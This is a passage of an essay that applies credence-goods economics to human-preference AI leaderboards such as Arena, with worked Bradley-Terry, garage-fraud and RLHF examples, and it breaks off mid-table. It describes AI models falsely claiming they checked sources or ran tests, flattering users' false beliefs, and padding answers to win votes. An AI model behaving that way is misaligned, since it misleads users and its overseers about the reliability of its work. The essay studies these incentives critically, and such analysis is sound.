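# Human preference leaderboards as markets for credence goods

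## How preference leaderboards work and what a credence good is

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by human votes. People put a question to two models and choose the answer they prefer, and a statistical procedure turns many such choices into a score for each model. The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Voters can see at once which answer is longer or better laid out, but very often they cannot tell which one is true. Economists have studied markets with the same problem since the 1970s. They call a car repair or medical treatment a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its worth even afterwards, and they have a theory of how sellers behave in such markets.

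### Arena's history and size

LMSYS, an academic group with members at Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego, opened the site in late April 2023. A week later Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published the first table, which ranked nine open models using 4,700 votes and put LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B first. They used human judges because it is very hard to write a program that grades answers in open-ended conversation. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the method in full, reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024.

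The project became a company in spring 2025 and, according to the news page of Arena (2026), took its present name on 28 January 2026. It then had more than five million monthly users by its own count. Five months later, in *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported totals of over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and ten million monthly visitors. These totals cover images, video, web development and more. The text leaderboard alone, dated 22 November (Arena, 2026), was based on 9,241,799 votes and listed 427 models.

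The data company Scale AI also ranks models on some of its datasets, using the same statistics as Arena but its own evaluators, according to its *Methodology*.

### One battle

Arena users write their own questions. Suppose one asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. One answer gives four days in a single sentence, while the other gives ten days, under headings, with a paragraph on storage containers. Arena's *How It Works* tells the voter to decide which answer "best fits your needs". In the design that Chiang and colleagues describe, the voter can pick either answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they can choose a winner.

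The site shows the models' names straight after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. The site draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), so the user never chooses the models. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), each public model usually has an equal chance of appearing, though new and leading models appear more often.

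Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only a limited number of battles for the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. Another discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity ("What is your name?"), and a third drops voters whose choices look statistically arbitrary. These filters protect the count against spam and partisanship, but none involves checking the facts in an answer.

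Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which it converts into battles midway. Arena found that voters in these chats leaned towards the answer on the left, and that models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns had an advantage. It added a term for each bias to the fit.

### From votes to a rank

The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. Each AI model gets one number, its Bradley-Terry score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

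P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Two models with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning a battle. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, and it weights the battles so that models which appear often do not dominate.

Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a released AI model mostly stays the same, and the site keeps every past vote. In December 2023 LMSYS therefore switched to calculating ratings from all the votes at once, as its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained, and the ratings became much steadier.

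Suppose models A and B are compared 100 times, with 55 wins for A, 35 wins for B, and 10 ties. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so A's record is 60 to 40. With only these two models, the best fit is a − b = ln(60/40), or about 0.405. Now suppose B also has a 60 to 40 record against a third model, C. Then a − c is about 0.811, and the formula gives A a 69% chance against C even if the two have never been compared. A site with 427 models can therefore rank them all without comparing every pair many times.

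The published figures look like chess ratings because they are Bradley-Terry parameters converted to the Elo scale. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* multiplies each parameter by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adds a constant, so A's lead of 0.405 over B becomes about 70 points. A technical post by Arena loosely describes the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which omits the division by ln 10.

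On the November 2026 text leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A seven-point lead means that Carbon should win about 51% of battles between the two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena lists at roughly a hundredth of the price, had 1,436 points, so Carbon should win about 63% of battles against it. These percentages are approximate because the statistical fit behind the published scores can also adjust for features such as length and formatting.

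A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the board. Its raw rank is its place in the order of scores. Arena also prints a rank spread, calculated from the confidence intervals, which are the margins of error around each score. The best rank a model could hold is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches higher than the bottom of its own. LMArena published the code, so anyone can rerun the calculation on the votes it releases.

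Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 50 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, and no particular score means that a model is usually right. A vote for the better-sounding of two wrong answers counts as much as a vote for a right answer over a wrong one. The margins of error reflect only chance variation in which votes were collected. If most voters prefer the incorrect ten-day answer about rice, collecting more votes will only measure that preference more precisely.

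### Search, experience and credence

According to the survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search goods from experience goods, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) added credence goods. A buyer can judge a search attribute, such as a coat's colour, before using the product. The buyer discovers an experience attribute, such as whether the coat leaks, by using it. A credence attribute stays hidden even after use, so the wearer may never learn whether the wool came from the farm on the label. Because one coat has all three kinds of attribute, it helps to classify attributes rather than whole products.

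Economists use "credence good" in two senses. In the first, which the coat illustrates, the buyer can't learn the good's quality even by owning it. In the second, used by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, an expert seller knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. Their standard example is a garage, which both diagnoses the problem and sells the repair. The customer can tell afterwards whether the car runs, but not whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment, because either would have fixed it.

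AI answers are credence goods in both senses. Someone who describes a chest pain to a chatbot does not know whether she needs brief reassurance or an ambulance, so she depends on the model for the diagnosis as well as the advice, like the customer of a garage. Someone who asks about rice knows he needs a number but cannot tell whether the number he gets is true, like the buyer of wool. Most of the worry about leaderboards concerns false statements, which fall under the second sense, but the formal theory of fraud by experts developed around the first, so applying its results to the second requires some care.

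Sorted this way, the main attributes of an answer come out as follows for a voter who doesn't already know the subject.

| Attribute of the answer | What reading shows | What use adds | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | Everything | Nothing | Search |
| Whether code runs | Whether it looks plausible | Whether it works on the cases tried | Experience |
| Truth of factual claims | Whether they sound right | Sometimes a failure, often nothing | Credence |
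| Support from cited sources | That a citation is there | Nothing, unless the user opens the source and reads it | Credence |
| Omissions | Nothing, unless the rival answer fills the gap | Rarely anything | Credence |

The advice about the rice belongs in the third row even though the user later eats the rice. Staying well after eating it at nine days does not show that the advice of ten days was sound, and a user who falls ill may blame another food, such as the fish.

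The sorting depends on the reader. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself, such as a patient with medical training, may face no credence problem. One of Arena's examples of a checkable claim is that a certain error-measuring function in PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning, does not combine its results into one number by default. The claim is false, because the function averages them by default. A specialist spots the error on reading, and a beginner who runs the code may discover it when one number comes back instead of a list. A voter who does not program has no way to notice it.

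Voters who lack the knowledge to judge an answer could in principle look up most facts, but this takes time. When Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students re-judge 160 battles using a search engine, each battle took three to five minutes on average. The crowd agreed with a student on 72% to 83% of the battles. Two students agreed with each other five to ten percentage points more often, a gap the researchers attributed mostly to ordinary voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. When two students disagreed, the usual reason was that the prompt had no single right answer. Arena acknowledges that votes may not reflect factuality because checking facts by hand is slow. In about 76% of the text battles Arena sampled, at least one answer contained a claim that someone could check on the web.

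### Why the timing of the vote matters

In an ordinary market, buyers punish sellers for poor experience attributes, though slowly. Someone whose coat leaks shops elsewhere the next winter. Arena's voters usually judge answers after reading them but before using them. A programmer who pastes the winning code into a project the next morning and finds that it crashes has already voted, and a second vote would not count because the models' names have been revealed. She could test both programs before voting, and some voters surely do, but the site does not require it and testing takes far longer than clicking. For a voter who only reads the answers, whether the code runs is as hidden as whether a date is right, so experience attributes more or less become credence attributes.

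Arena has partly fixed this for products that can run on the page. In web-development battles, the voter sees the finished application and can find a broken button before choosing. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that the site shows applications with errors too. Since June 2026, Arena has also run a leaderboard for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. It draws on behaviour during the task, such as whether users download the files or ask for a retry. This adds some evidence from use, but neither change helps much with the rice example.

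### Where the comparison with a market is loose

Arena's voters pay nothing, so they lose no money by voting carelessly. A car owner who distrusts a garage, by contrast, has money at stake and therefore a reason to check its work. Arena's money comes from developers and companies that buy evaluations. Voters also do not choose a seller. The site picks the two models and hides their names, so voters cannot return to a model that served them well or avoid one that misled them. Other people read the ranking to decide which model to use. A voter is perhaps less like a customer than like an inspector who tests goods for other people but is no better equipped to judge them.

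The most important difference is that many voters probably know the answer before they ask. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and Arena describes people coming to "stress-test" them. A natural way to test a chatbot is to ask about one's own job or home town. Truth is then a search attribute, because the voter can see whether an answer is true as easily as whether it has headings, and a false answer can lose immediately. The severity of the whole problem depends on how common such votes are, which is hard to say. Other prompts ask for a poem or a story, where there may be no fact to get wrong.

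So the parts of the theory that depend on prices, or on customers being able to leave, must be adapted before they apply to Arena. The part about what a buyer can and cannot observe needs much less adaptation, at least for questions that voters could not have answered themselves.

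## What economic theory says about sellers whose quality cannot be judged

By the early 2000s economists had built many models of sellers who both diagnose a problem and sell the cure, and similar models often gave opposite results on whether competition keeps such sellers honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer traced the disagreement to a few assumptions. They built one simple model and reproduced most of the earlier results by dropping one assumption or another. Their main result is that prices alone stop experts from cheating under certain conditions, few of which a leaderboard meets.

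### A garage with two repairs

A man's car breaks down. The fault is either minor or major, and he knows only the probability h that it is major. A cheap repair fixes only a minor fault, while an expensive repair fixes either. A running car is worth v to him and a broken one is worth nothing.

The mechanic posts a price for each repair, and the customer looks at the prices and decides whether to come in. If he does, the diagnosis costs him d, including his time. Only the mechanic can see the fault, and she recommends one of the repairs. If he accepts, she bills him for that repair but may carry out a different one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that she is honest whenever cheating would not earn her more.

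The car runs after three of the four combinations of fault and repair. The customer learns that something went wrong only when a major fault gets the cheap repair.

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates the three possible frauds with a leaking cooler. In undertreatment, the mechanic replaces a gasket although the cooler itself is broken, and it leaks again after a few days. In overtreatment, she fits a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough. In overcharging, she fits a gasket but bills for a cooler. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources, while overcharging at first only moves money from the customer to the mechanic. However, customers who fear being overcharged may put off repairs they need.

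If customers cannot see which parts a mechanic used, she can overcharge by billing for a cooler she did not fit. This is cheaper than fitting a cooler the customer does not need, so she has no reason to overtreat. Overtreatment is therefore a danger mainly where customers can see the work but cannot tell whether they needed it.

### The four assumptions

| Assumption | Meaning | What can go wrong without it |
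|---|---|---|
| Similar buyers | All customers have the same h and the same v | A seller with market power overtreats or undertreats some of them |
| Commitment | The customer accepts treatment from whoever made the diagnosis | If he also cannot see the treatment, he risks overcharging or pays for two diagnoses |
| Liability | The seller cannot supply the cheap treatment when the customer needs the expensive one | Undertreatment |
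| Observable treatment | The seller cannot bill for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one | Overcharging |

Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that if buyers are similar and committed, either liability or observable treatment is enough to prevent all three frauds. Liability directly blocks only undertreatment, and observable treatment directly blocks only overcharging, but in each case prices remove the seller's incentive to commit the other two frauds.

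"Similar" here means alike in their needs and in how much they value a repair. A garage without rivals can exploit differences in need. It sells an honest diagnosis at a high price to customers who probably have a minor fault. It sells the others a major repair at a low price without really examining the car, though some of them need only a minor one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer remarked that the literature up to 2006 had ignored differences in buyers' expertise. Arena's voters differ widely in expertise.

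### Equal mark-ups

Suppose customers can see which repair they get but have no claim against a mechanic who undertreats them. A running car is worth 10. The cheap repair costs the garage 2 and the expensive one costs 6. Half of the faults are major, and diagnosis is free. The table shows what happens to 100 customers under three price lists.

| Prices (cheap, expensive) | Mark-ups | Repairs sold | Cars fixed | Garage's profit | Customers' gain | Total gain |
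|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 1 and 3 | 100 expensive | 100 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 5 and 7 | 3 and 1 | 100 cheap | 50 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 50 of each | 100 | 300 | 300 | 600 |

At prices of 3 and 9, the mechanic earns 1 on a cheap repair and 3 on an expensive one, so she recommends the expensive repair to everybody. Every car runs and nobody complains, but 50 customers buy a repair that costs 4 more to carry out than the one they needed, which wastes 200. At prices of 5 and 7, she earns more on the cheap repair, so she sells only that, and 50 cars still don't run. At prices of 5 and 9, she earns 3 on either repair, so she has no reason to misreport the fault, and each customer gets the right repair.

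In general, let the prices be p₁ and p₂ and the costs c₁ and c₂, for the cheap and the expensive treatment. If p₂ − c₂ is larger than p₁ − c₁, the expert always sells the expensive treatment, and if it is smaller she always sells the cheap one. She treats honestly only when

p₁ − c₁ = p₂ − c₂.

In the model, the seller considers only money whenever she can make more of it, so even a tiny difference in profit either way makes her diagnosis worthless.

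The garage earns 300 under all three price lists, but it can earn more with honest prices because customers know the costs and can work out from the prices what the mechanic will do. A garage that charges 3 and 9 can switch to 6 and 10, a mark-up of 4 on each repair, and raise its profit from 300 to 400. Its customers also gain, because they now pay 8 on average instead of 9. Together, the garage and its customers share the 200 previously wasted on unnecessary repairs.

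Customers get honest treatment with or without competition, which affects only who gets the benefit. A single garage raises the common mark-up until it has taken the whole gain, while rival garages undercut one another until the mark-up is zero and the prices are 2 and 6. Dulleck and Kerschbamer saw possible evidence of equal mark-ups in garages that set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for every job.

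### When the buyer cannot see the treatment

Suppose the customer waits in another room and cannot tell one repair from the other, but pays only if the car runs. Liability rules out undertreatment, and overtreatment would only raise the mechanic's costs. But the mechanic is still tempted to bill every job as the expensive one. Customers expect this and look only at the higher price, so garages charge a single price for any repair. With the numbers above, competing garages charge 4. They make 2 on each minor fault and lose 2 on each major one, and no garage gains by lying about the fault.

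Garages can keep charging a single price only while customers stay with the garage that diagnoses them. If a second opinion is cheap, another garage can offer to fix only minor faults for 3. It attracts the customers with minor faults, who are the profitable ones, and the garages that charged 4 are left with the major faults and have to raise their price to 6. Customers then try the cheaper garage first, and those with major faults pay for two diagnoses. This problem disappears when customers can see which repair they get, because garages can then keep the price of each repair close to its cost, and customers gain nothing by shopping around.

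The worst outcome arises when the customer can neither see the treatment nor hold the mechanic to account. The mechanic then fits the cheap part every time and charges her higher price, and half the cars stay broken. Customers know this, so they will pay up to 5, the average value of a visit that fixes the car half the time. If nine faults in ten were major, a visit would be worth only 1, less than the 2 that even the cheap repair costs the garage. Nobody would come, and the market would collapse.

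### How much fraud survives competition

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, had been less hopeful about markets. They argued that competition limits fraud without ending it. A firm that prescribes more work earns more from each customer who stays but loses more customers to its rivals, so it will "take fraud up to the point where the expected marginal profit is zero".

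Dulleck and Kerschbamer found a similar balance in their model when customers cannot see the repair but can go elsewhere, and when garages are not entirely free to set prices. Suppose that the cheap repair costs 2 and sells for 3, while the expensive one sells at its cost of 6. Recommending the cheap repair for a minor fault earns a sure profit of 1. Billing the same job as a major repair earns 4 if the customer agrees and nothing if he leaves, so overcharging is more profitable only if more than a quarter of customers accept. In equilibrium, garages sometimes overcharge, and customers refuse some recommendations for expensive repairs, including honest ones.

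Dulleck and Kerschbamer disagree with Darby and Karni about prices. They argue that the kind of fraud Darby and Karni described, where customers can see the work, happens only when prices are fixed from outside. If garages could set their own prices, one of them would charge the same mark-up on every repair and win the customers. Karni returned to the question almost half a century later in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020). Chiu and Karni modelled two garages that charge the same hourly rate and differ only in the length of their queues. They found no equilibrium without fraud, and the amount of fraud depended on the queues.

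Queues matter because an hourly rate gives equal mark-ups on all repairs only when the garage is busy. If other customers are waiting, an unnecessary hour on one car costs the mechanic an hour's pay on the next, but if the garage is empty, the extra hour is pure profit. An idle mechanic would be indifferent between replacing a fuse and replacing an engine only if both jobs earned the same profit. Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubted that customers would accept this, because they thought most people would speak ill of a mechanic who made as much profit on a fuse as on an engine. They ended by advising readers to choose an expert with a long queue.

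This is a serious concession, because it means that the equal mark-up result may fail in the kind of trade it describes, even when customers can see the work and refuse to pay for a car that doesn't run. Wolinsky, in *Competition in Markets for Credence Goods*, concluded that even intense competition leaves a mark-up over cost in the price of the less expensive services. The evidence on whether competition reduces fraud is mixed. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, found more fraud in the laboratory under price competition than with fixed prices, while Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market*, found less overcharging among German garages that faced more competition.

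### The three frauds in an AI answer

This theory can be applied to AI answers by analogy, with the model's developer in place of the garage and an answer's chance of winning a vote in place of the price. A model trained towards whatever wins votes may come to give the same answers that a dishonest developer would have chosen, even if its developer intends no fraud.

On a leaderboard, undertreatment is a thin or wrong answer that looks complete. For example, someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model writes a fluent paragraph about drowsiness but leaves out a dangerous effect on the heart. The car repair analogy understates the problem with AI. The driver of an undertreated car finds out when it won't start, and liability depends on his finding out. The voter may never find out, so she can be satisfied in all four combinations of need and treatment, while the driver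 is satisfied in only three.

AI also looks better than the mechanic in the theory because she always diagnoses the fault correctly and so does the wrong repair only by choice, whereas a model that gives a wrong answer may have been unable to produce the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately left out differences in experts' ability and diagnostic effort, and many AI errors surely come from these.

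The equivalent of overtreatment is needless length, such as the paragraph on storage containers in the longer answer about rice. The user can see the extra paragraph and spends time reading it, but he doesn't know whether he needed it, just as a driver can see a new engine without knowing whether his car needed one.

For a model, the equivalent of overcharging is claiming work it did not do. An answer might attribute a figure to three official sources that the model never opened, or include a claim that a program passed its tests when the model never ran it. Writing such a sentence takes very little time and computing power compared with doing the search or running the test.

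The analogy is weakest on price, which the theory's hopeful result depends on. A mechanic can win customers' trust by changing her price list, but a developer cannot choose how much more often a long answer beats a short one, because voters' tastes decide that. If length adds more to the chance of winning than it costs to produce, the developer is like the garage that charges 3 and 9, except that the developer cannot switch to 5 and 9.

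Accuracy faces a different problem. Voters who cannot tell a true answer from an equally polished false one choose each equally often, even though the true one may have taken more work. This is like the garage that charges a single price and has no liability, where the mechanic fits the cheap part every time. The comparison does not hold when the voter knows the subject or when accuracy takes no extra work.

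### Observable treatment is not fact checking

Economists use "verifiability" to mean that a customer can observe which treatment the seller provided, a much narrower meaning than the fact-checking the word can suggest in discussions of AI. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the common advice to ask the mechanic to put the part she replaced in the boot of your car. The old part is evidence that she replaced something, but most customers can't examine it for a defect to learn whether it needed replacing.

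For an AI answer, the equivalent of the part in the boot is a record of what the model did, such as the searches and code it ran and the pages it opened. With that record, a voter could catch the false claim about three official sources, but she could not tell whether the model had understood the sources or whether they were right.

Claim checking means testing the statements in an answer against outside sources. A checker can catch a wrong storage time for rice even if the record shows that the model ran every search it claimed. But it would find nothing wrong with an answer five times too long if every sentence was true. Like a test drive after a car repair, claim checking bears on whether the treatment worked rather than on what was done, and a rule of liability needs that kind of evidence.

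### Effort moves to the measured task

The garage model treats each job separately and does not explain how sellers divide their effort among the different qualities of what they sell. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem for employees. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may let quality slip or mistreat the machines.

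Suppose that an employer can measure one task exactly and another not at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of the measured task then reduces to

reward = B₁ − B₂ × s.

The best reward for the measured task is B₁ − sB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer, and s is the effort that each extra unit on the measured task takes away from the other. Suppose that for a school B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4. If an extra hour of test drill takes half an hour from everything else, the best reward is 3 − 2 = 1. If it takes a full hour, the best reward is 3 − 4 = −1, and the school would do better to discourage drill than to pay for it. But s can also be negative, for example if teaching pupils to read for the test also helps them to think, and then the case for paying by results becomes stronger.

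When a buyer can measure only part of a seller's work, it can be best to pay no bonus for that part. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worthless to her. They assume that the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and detail. The owner can then simply ask him to take care. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, each hour spent on detail costs him money, so he spends none. A fixed fee is therefore best, even if she can measure speed perfectly and the bonus involves no risk for him.

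Developers, like the builder, must divide limited resources, in their case researchers and computing power, between making answers more attractive and making them more often correct. An attractive answer wins votes directly, while correctness helps only when voters can recognise it, so the incentive to favour attractiveness should be strongest on questions where few voters can tell whether an answer is correct.

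The size of this effect depends on s, and here the case against leaderboards is less clear than the teacher example suggests. Some improvements to a model probably make its answers both clearer and more accurate, so s is negative for them. Other work, such as training a model to use more headings, may do nothing for accuracy and take time that could have been spent improving it. Votes are also not a developer's only incentive, since a company that sells a coding model to banks has reason to care whether the code works.

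Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are hard to apply to leaderboards. One is to pay a fixed fee, but Arena cannot do this with developers because their reward for a high rank comes from the customers and investors who read the leaderboard. Another is to split the work, so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Developers can divide their staff this way, but the same answer still has to be both readable and true, and the voter still gives it a single vote.

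### Buyers who expect to be cheated

The customer in the garage model is very hard to fool. He knows what each repair costs the mechanic, an assumption that Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call very strong, and he uses her prices to work out what she will do. If she always fits the cheap part, he knows that his chance of a running car is one half, and he will pay at most 5. A more trusting customer who is told he is getting the expensive repair would expect a running car and pay up to 10.

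Raters may be more like the trusting customer. In *Truth-Bias and Detection Accuracy*, Serota applied a model from research on lying in conversation to advertising. In that model, people's judgements of honesty depend on their truth-bias (their tendency to believe what others tell them) and on how many of the messages are false. If 80 claims in 100 are true, someone who believes everything will be right about those 80 and miss all 20 false ones. People may well be more suspicious of advertisements than of chatbot answers, since they know an advertiser is trying to sell them something.

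A bad answer can include a confident tone or an unsupported claim that the model checked its sources as easily as a good one can, so a wary voter would give no credit for either, but a trusting voter would. Customers' suspicion costs a dishonest mechanic money, which gives mechanics a reason to post prices that prove their honesty. If voters are not suspicious, developers lose nothing by overclaiming, and a developer whose model admits its doubts may lose votes.

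## From votes to rankings: which traits should win

Trusting voters give developers little reason to make answers correct, but some voters know the subject and catch mistakes. So how closely a ranking reflects accuracy depends on how often voters notice errors. A small model of a single vote makes this relationship exact.

### A model of one vote

The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Two AI models answer the same prompts. Model B writes more attractive answers, and its style advantage is s. Model A makes fewer mistakes. An answer from A contains an error with probability e_A, and an answer from B with probability e_B. Voters notice an error that is present with probability d, the detection rate, and a noticed error costs an answer k. Then

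log-odds that B beats A = s − k × d × (e_B − e_A).

These log-odds equal the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores, so multiplying them by 173.7 gives a lead in Arena points. Let s be 0.2, so B would win 55% of battles if nobody noticed errors. Let k be 2, so an answer with a noticed error wins about 12% of the time against an equally attractive answer without one. B makes an error in 30% of its answers and A in 15%.

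| Detection rate | Log-odds for B | B's chance of winning | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.03 = 0.17 | 54% | B by about 30 points |
| 0.67 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 50% | None |
| 1 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 48% | A by about 17 points |

If voters notice one error in ten, B leads comfortably even though it is wrong twice as often as A. A catches up only when voters notice two errors in three. Thirty points is a large lead at the top of the board, where seven points separated the first two models in November 2026.

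The formula is a linear approximation. It penalizes B for its average number of noticed errors, but in each real battle the voter either notices an error or doesn't. If we calculate those cases separately and assume that errors in the two answers are independent, B still leads by 30 points at a detection rate of 0.1, but A's lead at a detection rate of 1 shrinks from 17 points to 12. The models tie at a rate of about 0.73 instead of 0.67. The approximation becomes less accurate as noticed errors become more common.

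The detection rate is also an average over very different voters. Suppose a third of voters ask about things they already know and catch every error, while the rest catch one in ten. The average rate is then 0.4, and B still leads by about 14 points. So a fairly large minority of well-informed voters can halve B's lead without changing the order.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that voters detect errors at the same rate in both models. A fluent answer may hide its errors better. If voters catch half of A's errors but only a quarter of B's, they notice an error in 7.5% of each model's answers, and B keeps its whole style advantage, worth 35 points. In that case, B's polish both attracts votes and conceals mistakes.

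### Why voters reasonably favour detail

A voter who can't check an answer has to judge it by what she can see. This is often sensible, since someone who knows a subject well can usually say more about it. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) fitted an economic model of consumer choice to Arena votes. Caoui warned that longer answers are probably also more complete and accurate, qualities the data do not record, because a full answer to a complex question needs more words. Part of voters' apparent taste for long answers may therefore be a taste for complete ones.

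People also look for signs that an explanation is unreliable. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that participants answering factual questions with ChatGPT's help treated internal contradictions as one such sign. Spotting a contradiction requires careful reading but no knowledge of the subject.

Suppose that when two answers disagree about a fact, the more detailed one is right in 65 cases out of 100. A voter who always picks the more detailed answer will be right 65 times, while one who tosses a coin will be right about 50 times. A voter has no better rule unless she looks the fact up.

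Her rule worked because detail was a by-product of knowledge. Once developers learn that detail wins votes, they can train a model to add it whether or not its answers are accurate. If every model gives detailed answers, the rule no longer distinguishes the better models from the weaker ones, and if only the weaker models have added detail, the rule favors them.

### How a cue loses its information

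Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much information survives this kind of manipulation. Their examples include websites that chase search rankings and sellers who buy fake reviews, but the model fits detail in AI answers quite well:

observed detail = natural detail + m × w × g.

Natural detail is the detail an AI model would include if nobody rewarded detail, and here it stands for knowledge. Voters give detail a weight of w. Developers differ in g, their ability or willingness to pad answers, and m measures how easy padding is in general.

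In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, and natural detail and g vary equally widely and are unrelated. If voters ignore detail, nobody pads, and detail is a perfect guide to knowledge. A naive voter who learned this would give detail a weight of 1. But developers would then pad, and only half of the variation in detail would still reflect knowledge, so the voter would do better with a weight of 0.5. At 0.5 developers pad less, so the best weight rises again. The process settles at about 0.68, where the weight voters use is the best one given the padding it causes. Detail is still informative there, but less than when voters ignored it.

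Voters as a group would do better still if they gave detail a weight of 0.59. Developers would pad less, which would make detail more informative, and that gain would outweigh the loss from underusing it. But each voter would then see that detail deserves a weight of 0.74, and she would have no reason to give it less, since her one vote has no effect on what developers do. An organisation that sets the rules for a whole ranking could hold the weight down. Frankel and Kartik similarly argue that one bank that underuses credit data merely falls behind its competitors, so the remedy has to come from a government or from the banks acting together.

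Information is lost here only because developers differ in how much they pad. If they all padded equally, every answer would be longer, but the longest would still come from the most knowledgeable model. A cue also stays informative if better models can produce it more easily than worse ones, which is probably true of working code and almost certainly not of headings. The prediction that visible features lose their value therefore applies most strongly to those any model can easily add.

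In the long run, manipulation can remove all the useful information from a signal. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models one party who watches another's performance over time and decides when to end the relationship, while the other secretly inflates the results at a cost. As both become extremely patient, the observer learns nothing useful from performance. Arena's voters have no continuing relationship with a developer, so this is a limiting case rather than a forecast.

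### How training enlarges a small preference

It might seem that if voters choose the more polished answer 54% of the time, the effect on AI models must be small. Training can enlarge it a great deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's choices between answers to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this affects sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. Their formula for the effect of training holds for other traits too. If a chatbot writes only two kinds of answer, it comes down to

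new odds = old odds × exp(β × difference in reward),

where β is the strength of the training. Take a chatbot that gives polished and plain answers equally often, and let the difference in reward be 0.17, the log-odds from the first row of the table above. At a β of 1 it gives polished answers 54% of the time, the same as their share of the vote. At a β of 10 the figure is 85%, and at 30 it is 99%. Voters who only slightly prefer polish can end up with a chatbot that offers almost nothing else.

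The same mathematics gives a reason for hope, because when training is weak, occasional votes by people who recognise a bad mistake can outweigh many mild preferences from people who don't. The effect of weak training depends on the average log-odds over pairs of answers, not on the number of pairs in which the bad answer is the favourite. Suppose a polished wrong answer is slightly preferred in nine pairs out of ten, at log-odds of 0.2, but heavily rejected in the tenth, at −3, because its error is glaring. The average is −0.12, so training makes such answers rarer. Strong training can reverse this, because a few wrong answers with very high scores then count for more.

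Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Arena. A rater who shares the mistake in the question will prefer the answer that repeats it. For example, a voter who firmly believes that cooked rice keeps for ten days will see an error in the correct answer and none in the wrong one. The vote model leaves out such voters, who would make accuracy a disadvantage on the questions they are wrong about.

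### A market where few users can recognise reliability

AI developers compete for sales as well as leaderboard rank. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint posted in March 2026, models this wider market. Two firms each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality AI model. The high-quality one makes fewer errors, which is worth v to each user, but it is slower, which reduces each user's benefit by ℓ. It also costs the firm c more per user to run and a fixed sum to develop. The firms then set prices, and users choose a firm partly out of habit and familiarity.

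Everyone notices the price and the speed, but only a share λ of users can recognise the gain in reliability. The high-quality firm can pay for truthful certification, such as an independent audit, which raises λ. On average, users therefore see an advantage of

λ × v − ℓ,

although everyone who uses the better model gets v − ℓ. Demand depends on the advantage that users see, while their welfare depends on the one they get.

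An example with invented numbers shows the size of the gap. Suppose v is 10, ℓ and c are each 2, and the strength of users' attachment to one firm or the other is 10. Without certification, the preprint's formulas give the following amounts per user in the market.

| Users who recognise reliability | Most a firm would spend on development | Spending at which the better model is still worthwhile for society |
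|---|---|---|
| 30% | Nothing | 2.9 |
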